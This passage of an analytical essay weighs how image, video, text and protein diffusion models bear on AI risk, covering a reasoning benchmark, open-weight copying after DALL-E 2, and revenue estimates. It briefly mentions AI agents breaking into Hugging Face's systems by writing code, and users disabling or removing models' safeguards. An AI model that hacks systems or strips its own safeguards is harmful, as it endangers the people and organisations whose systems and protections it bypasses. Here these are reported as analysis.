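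*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test because it marks the working as well as the answer. A car that reaches the end of a maze by driving through a wall loses points. The score multiplies how much of the task a clip completes by how well it keeps the rules, and a rule broken x times earns 1/(x + 1) of its marks, so a clip that finishes the task but breaks every rule once gets half marks. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 came first with 51.0 out of 100, and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. These scores don't show how close the models are to general reasoning, because He and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one leading model could do and at least one could not. An AI judge marked the clips, and it agreed with people on which of two was better only 73 per cent of the time.

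He and colleagues then looked at half-finished clips from four open models to see when a model settles on its solution. Between the fourth and twentieth steps of noise removal, the models swapped one wrong solution for another in about a quarter of cases at each check, but swapped a wrong solution for a right one in less than 1 per cent. A language model can write out its reasoning, find a mistake and start again, which is much of what makes it useful for long tasks. The video models mostly refined their first solution. Even when the prompt spelled out the full solution, they often failed to draw it.

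More training helps, but mainly on similar problems. Another team had trained the open generator Wan2.2 on a million artificial puzzles. The training raised its VGI-Bench score by 40.5 points on tasks with the same structure as those puzzles and by 6.2 points on tasks with a different structure.

### Text and proteins

Diffusion also works on text. To train a text diffusion model, a developer hides random words in a passage and the network learns to fill them in. To write, the network starts with only blanks and fills in many at a time over several passes, which can be faster than writing one word after another. Google showed an experimental model of this kind, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. If this approach replaced word-by-word generation, image research would have contributed something important to frontier models. Safety researchers might also lose a useful tool, since they currently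 learn a lot from reading a model's reasoning in the order it was written.

For proteins, researchers add the noise to the positions of the molecule's parts and train the network to restore them. The network can then start from a random cloud of parts and produce the shape of a protein that doesn't exist in nature. A biologist can steer the process towards a protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. RFdiffusion, published by a group at the University of Washington in 2023, works this way. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 program for predicting how molecules fit together, also uses diffusion. This use of the method comes closest to a catastrophic risk, because a tool that designs medicines might also help somebody design a toxin.

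Consumer generators are not to blame for this, though. Researchers first proposed diffusion models in 2015, borrowing the idea from physics, and Ho and colleagues made them work well for images in 2020. The first papers on protein diffusion appeared by mid-2022, before Stable Diffusion came out. Biologists needed the published mathematics, and would have had it without any commercial image generators. Robotics is different, because DreamZero needed an expensive trained network as well as an idea.

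### What language models owe to video

The big gains of 2026 in coding, research and hacking came from language-based models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did it by writing and running code, and the knowledge of physical motion that video models learn doesn't help with that. Video generation does not appear to have been essential to these abilities, since Anthropic reached the frontier with a business built on text and code, and OpenAI cancelled its video training runs to put more computing power into coding and agents.

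That evidence applies to video generators but not to visual training in general. Frontier models read screenshots, charts and scanned pages, and an agent that operates a computer through its screen has to interpret what is displayed. Developers train models to do this mainly on images paired with text, and a model can learn to interpret images without learning to generate them. Video may help more when an agent has to act in a visual world. In Hafner and colleagues' Minecraft tests, an agent that imitated people did better when it started from the video-trained world model than from Gemma 3, although Gemma 3 had been trained with far more data and computing power.

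A developer could measure video generation's contribution by training two language models on the same budget, one of them partly on video generation, and comparing their skill at coding, planning and hacking. A laboratory may well have done this privately. Until one publishes the result, the best estimate is that consumer video generation has contributed little to the abilities that most worry alignment researchers today, and noticeably more to robotics.

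### DALL-E 2 and its copies

Nvidia could build DreamZero on Wan2.1 because Wan's developers had released its weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards. In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* (2022), Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argue from the example of image generators that dangerous AI will spread this way.

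OpenAI published its DALL-E 2 paper on 13 April 2022. To limit misuse, it removed offensive pictures from the training data, invited outsiders to attack the model, withheld the weights, put users on a waiting list, filtered both prompts and pictures, and banned people who repeatedly made forbidden requests. Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case in which anyone had used the model to produce a particularly offensive picture.

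Stability AI, a start-up, planned to give Stable Diffusion's weights to approved applicants on 22 August, but somebody leaked them a few days earlier. The model's filter worked poorly, and users could switch it off. People were soon using the model to make realistic pornography, less than five months after OpenAI had introduced its precautions against such uses.

Casper and colleagues conclude that safeguards on one model do little good if another company can build a similar model without them. They add that the first company makes this easier even if it keeps its methods secret, because investors are more willing to fund something they know is possible. They therefore reject the strategy of building powerful AI first to make sure it is safe, since this would make the technology arrive sooner and careless companies would soon have it too. They want researchers to stop working on the riskiest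 abilities, and governments to concentrate on the few companies able to invent new kinds of system, since inventing one is much harder than copying it.

Rombach and colleagues had published the method behind Stable Diffusion in 2021, before DALL-E 2 appeared, so OpenAI can't have given Stability the central idea. But according to Casper and colleagues, Stability confirmed that DALL-E 2 was a main source of inspiration. Perhaps DALL-E 2 generated excitement and made Stability more confident that people would want an image generator. If OpenAI had kept DALL-E 2 private, Stable Diffusion might have arrived months later, but probably not years later.

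One commenter put the worry about stronger systems most simply: existential risk depends only on the least safe actor. Suppose each company with a dangerous system has a 2 per cent chance of releasing it without adequate safeguards. If n companies have it and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

The risk is 2 per cent with one company, 10 per cent with five and 33 per cent with 20. These figures are too high if defenders learn from the first system how to protect themselves against the rest, and too low if newcomers are, as Stability was, more careless than the leader.

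### What the commenters objected to

The post said that image generators offered no fundamental benefit beyond entertainment, and most of the comments disputed this. One reader wrote that somebody in the 1910s could have condemned film in the same words, because film is entertaining and good for propaganda. The authors answered that film had obvious uses in education and communication, and asked for comparable uses of image generators. Another reader suggested better slides and scientific diagrams. The authors liked the idea but thought that a model trained on a smaller collection of diagrams would serve this purpose with less risk. Under a shorter version that Casper and colleagues posted on the Alignment Forum, a commenter added game developers, interior designers and amateur artists who can't afford paid software. The commenters had the stronger argument, because people plainly value making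 pictures and a model limited to diagrams would be no use to most of them.

A second objection was that society punishes bad uses of a tool and leaves the tool alone. People commit sex crimes with cameras, yet nobody regulates cameras to prevent them. Another reader said that governments restrict the applications of gene editing while encouraging the research. The authors replied that they weren't asking for a ban, and that use could be regulated if there were technical means of preventing misuse and enforcing the rules. Since there weren't, they wanted developers to delay the most powerful successors. The camera comparison is reasonable for deepfakes, because a court can punish the person who made one. It fails for systems that could help someone start a pandemic, which are the kind the authors cared most about, because punishment afterwards would be of little use.

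Readers also said that if OpenAI hadn't built an image generator, somebody else would have. Casper and colleagues accepted that such tools were probably inevitable, but "not this soon", and argued that every delay gives regulators and safety researchers more time. This is a fair answer as long as somebody uses the time. Between 2022 and 2025, American states passed many deepfake laws, but mostly in response to harm that had already happened.

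The most useful objection came from a commenter who complained that nobody had estimated how many people the generators would hurt. The commenter asked whether it was 100 a year, which would be sad but trivial beside extinction. The reply cited a 2019 study that had found about 15,000 deepfakes online, and argued that slowing the cycle of racing and copying would reduce both problems. Later evidence supports the reply on scale. The ten-country survey that Bengio and colleagues cite implies about 350 victims of fake intimate images among its respondents alone. But the survey is not evidence about extinction risk, and neither side tried to put a value on the benefits.

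### How far the copies lag behind

In He and colleagues' test, the best open video model came close to the closed ones, as we would expect if copying is as quick as Casper and colleagues feared. MiniMax-H3, one of three models that He and colleagues class as open source, scored 44.4, which put it 6.6 points behind Seedance 2.0 and ahead of Kling 3.0, Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. The other two scored only about 20. Open image models lag much further. On a version of the test for still pictures, the best open model scored 16.3 per cent, compared with 55.0 per cent for Google's Nano Banana Pro. However, these tests measure puzzle-solving, which a model doesn't need in order to make deepfakes for blackmail, so for deepfakes the gap may already be too small to matter.

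Language models matter more for catastrophic risk, and in the best-known case a rival caught up about as quickly as in image generation. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company kept the weights private, hid the full reasoning from users and revealed little about the training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model with similar scores in mathematics and coding. That took just over four months, slightly less than Stable Diffusion took to follow DALL-E 2, even though DeepSeek had no detailed account of o1's methods to copy.

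So the pattern holds for stronger systems, but R1 led to no catastrophe. Its abilities were limited, and the full model needs a rack of expensive chips, so fewer people could run it than Stable Diffusion, which worked on a good home graphics card. Cost therefore limits who can misuse a large model, though smaller versions usually follow and chips get cheaper. A lag of a few months also has some value, because a company whose new model is good at finding software flaws can use it to help others fix them before an open model can find them.

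The image generators were an early sign of this pattern more than a cause of it. Casper and colleagues mention that BLOOM, an open language model, had already imitated OpenAI's GPT-3 by 2022. DeepSeek would have had commercial and national reasons to match o1 even if Stable Diffusion had never existed. Open models also help researchers. The study by He and colleagues of half-finished clips used open models because it required access to the steps inside the generator. Safety researchers need the same access to study how a model reaches a decision.

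### Do pictures speed up the race?

Popular image tools could also raise risk by making companies hurry. OpenAI put a new image generator into ChatGPT in March 2025, and a craze for pictures in Miyazaki's style followed. Sam Altman said that ChatGPT had gained a million users in one hour. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said that more than 130 million people had made over 700 million pictures in roughly the first week. The immediate effect was to slow OpenAI's other work. Altman limited image requests because the company was short of chips, and warned that new releases would be late.

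An image product could instead speed up a rival's work on language models. Google released its image editor Nano Banana in August 2025, and monthly users of its Gemini app rose from 450 million in July to 650 million by October. Google didn't say how many came for the image editor, but press reports partly credited it for the growth. In early December, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared the "code red" that preceded GPT-5.2, so Nano Banana may have helped hasten that model's release. The more obvious cause is Gemini 3, a very strong language model that Google had released two weeks before the code red. If the code red brought GPT-5.2 forward by four weeks, and a fifth of that was due to concern about image generation, then image generation would account for less than a week.

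Launch dates are poor evidence that a company rushed a model, because a company can move an announcement by a few days to spoil a rival's news, but training a video model takes more than a week. Google announced Veo 2 in December 2024, a week after OpenAI opened Sora to the public. The announcement looks like a direct response, but Wiedemer and colleagues note that Google didn't release the model until the following April. Internal schedules showing that a company cut its safety tests after a competitor's launch would be better evidence, but such documents usually come out only in lawsuits.

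Income is easier to estimate. If pictures bring in N extra subscribers who pay $20 a month, and a share m of that money is left after the cost of serving them, the proportion of a frontier budget F that they could finance is

N × $240 × m ÷ F

The table assumes that half the money is left. The two budgets are also assumptions, but Anthropic's named computing contracts would come to about $106 billion a year if spread over six years.

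| Extra subscribers | Left over each year | Share of a $20 billion budget | Share of a $100 billion budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $120 million | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 5 million | $600 million | 3% | 0.6% |
| 20 million | $2.4 billion | 12% | 2.4% |

The top row is probably the most accurate for OpenAI's 2025 launch. The Information, a technology news site, reported around the start of April that ChatGPT had 20 million paying subscribers, up from 15.5 million at the end of 2024. The image generator had been out for only about a week, so most of the 4.5 million new subscribers must have joined for other reasons. Some people will have subscribed for the images later, and others will have subscribed for them and then cancelled. The share is even smaller for Google, since advertising already funds its AI research.

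Even a frontier budget a few per cent larger would not speed up progress much. If frontier budgets triple every year and progress depends on the logarithm of spending, a budget 1 per cent larger brings each advance forward by ln(1.01) ÷ ln(3) of a year, or about three days, and a budget 3 per cent larger by about ten days.

Subscription revenue doesn't include the effect of image generation on a company's reputation with investors, who may pay more for a business with hundreds of millions of users even if most use it free. That effect could be worth more than the fees, but serving those users, including generating their free images, also costs money. Video has been a worse business for OpenAI. Even at the lower estimate of its losses, Sora would have lost about $200 million in seven months, more than the company would have left over in a year from a million subscribers who like making images.
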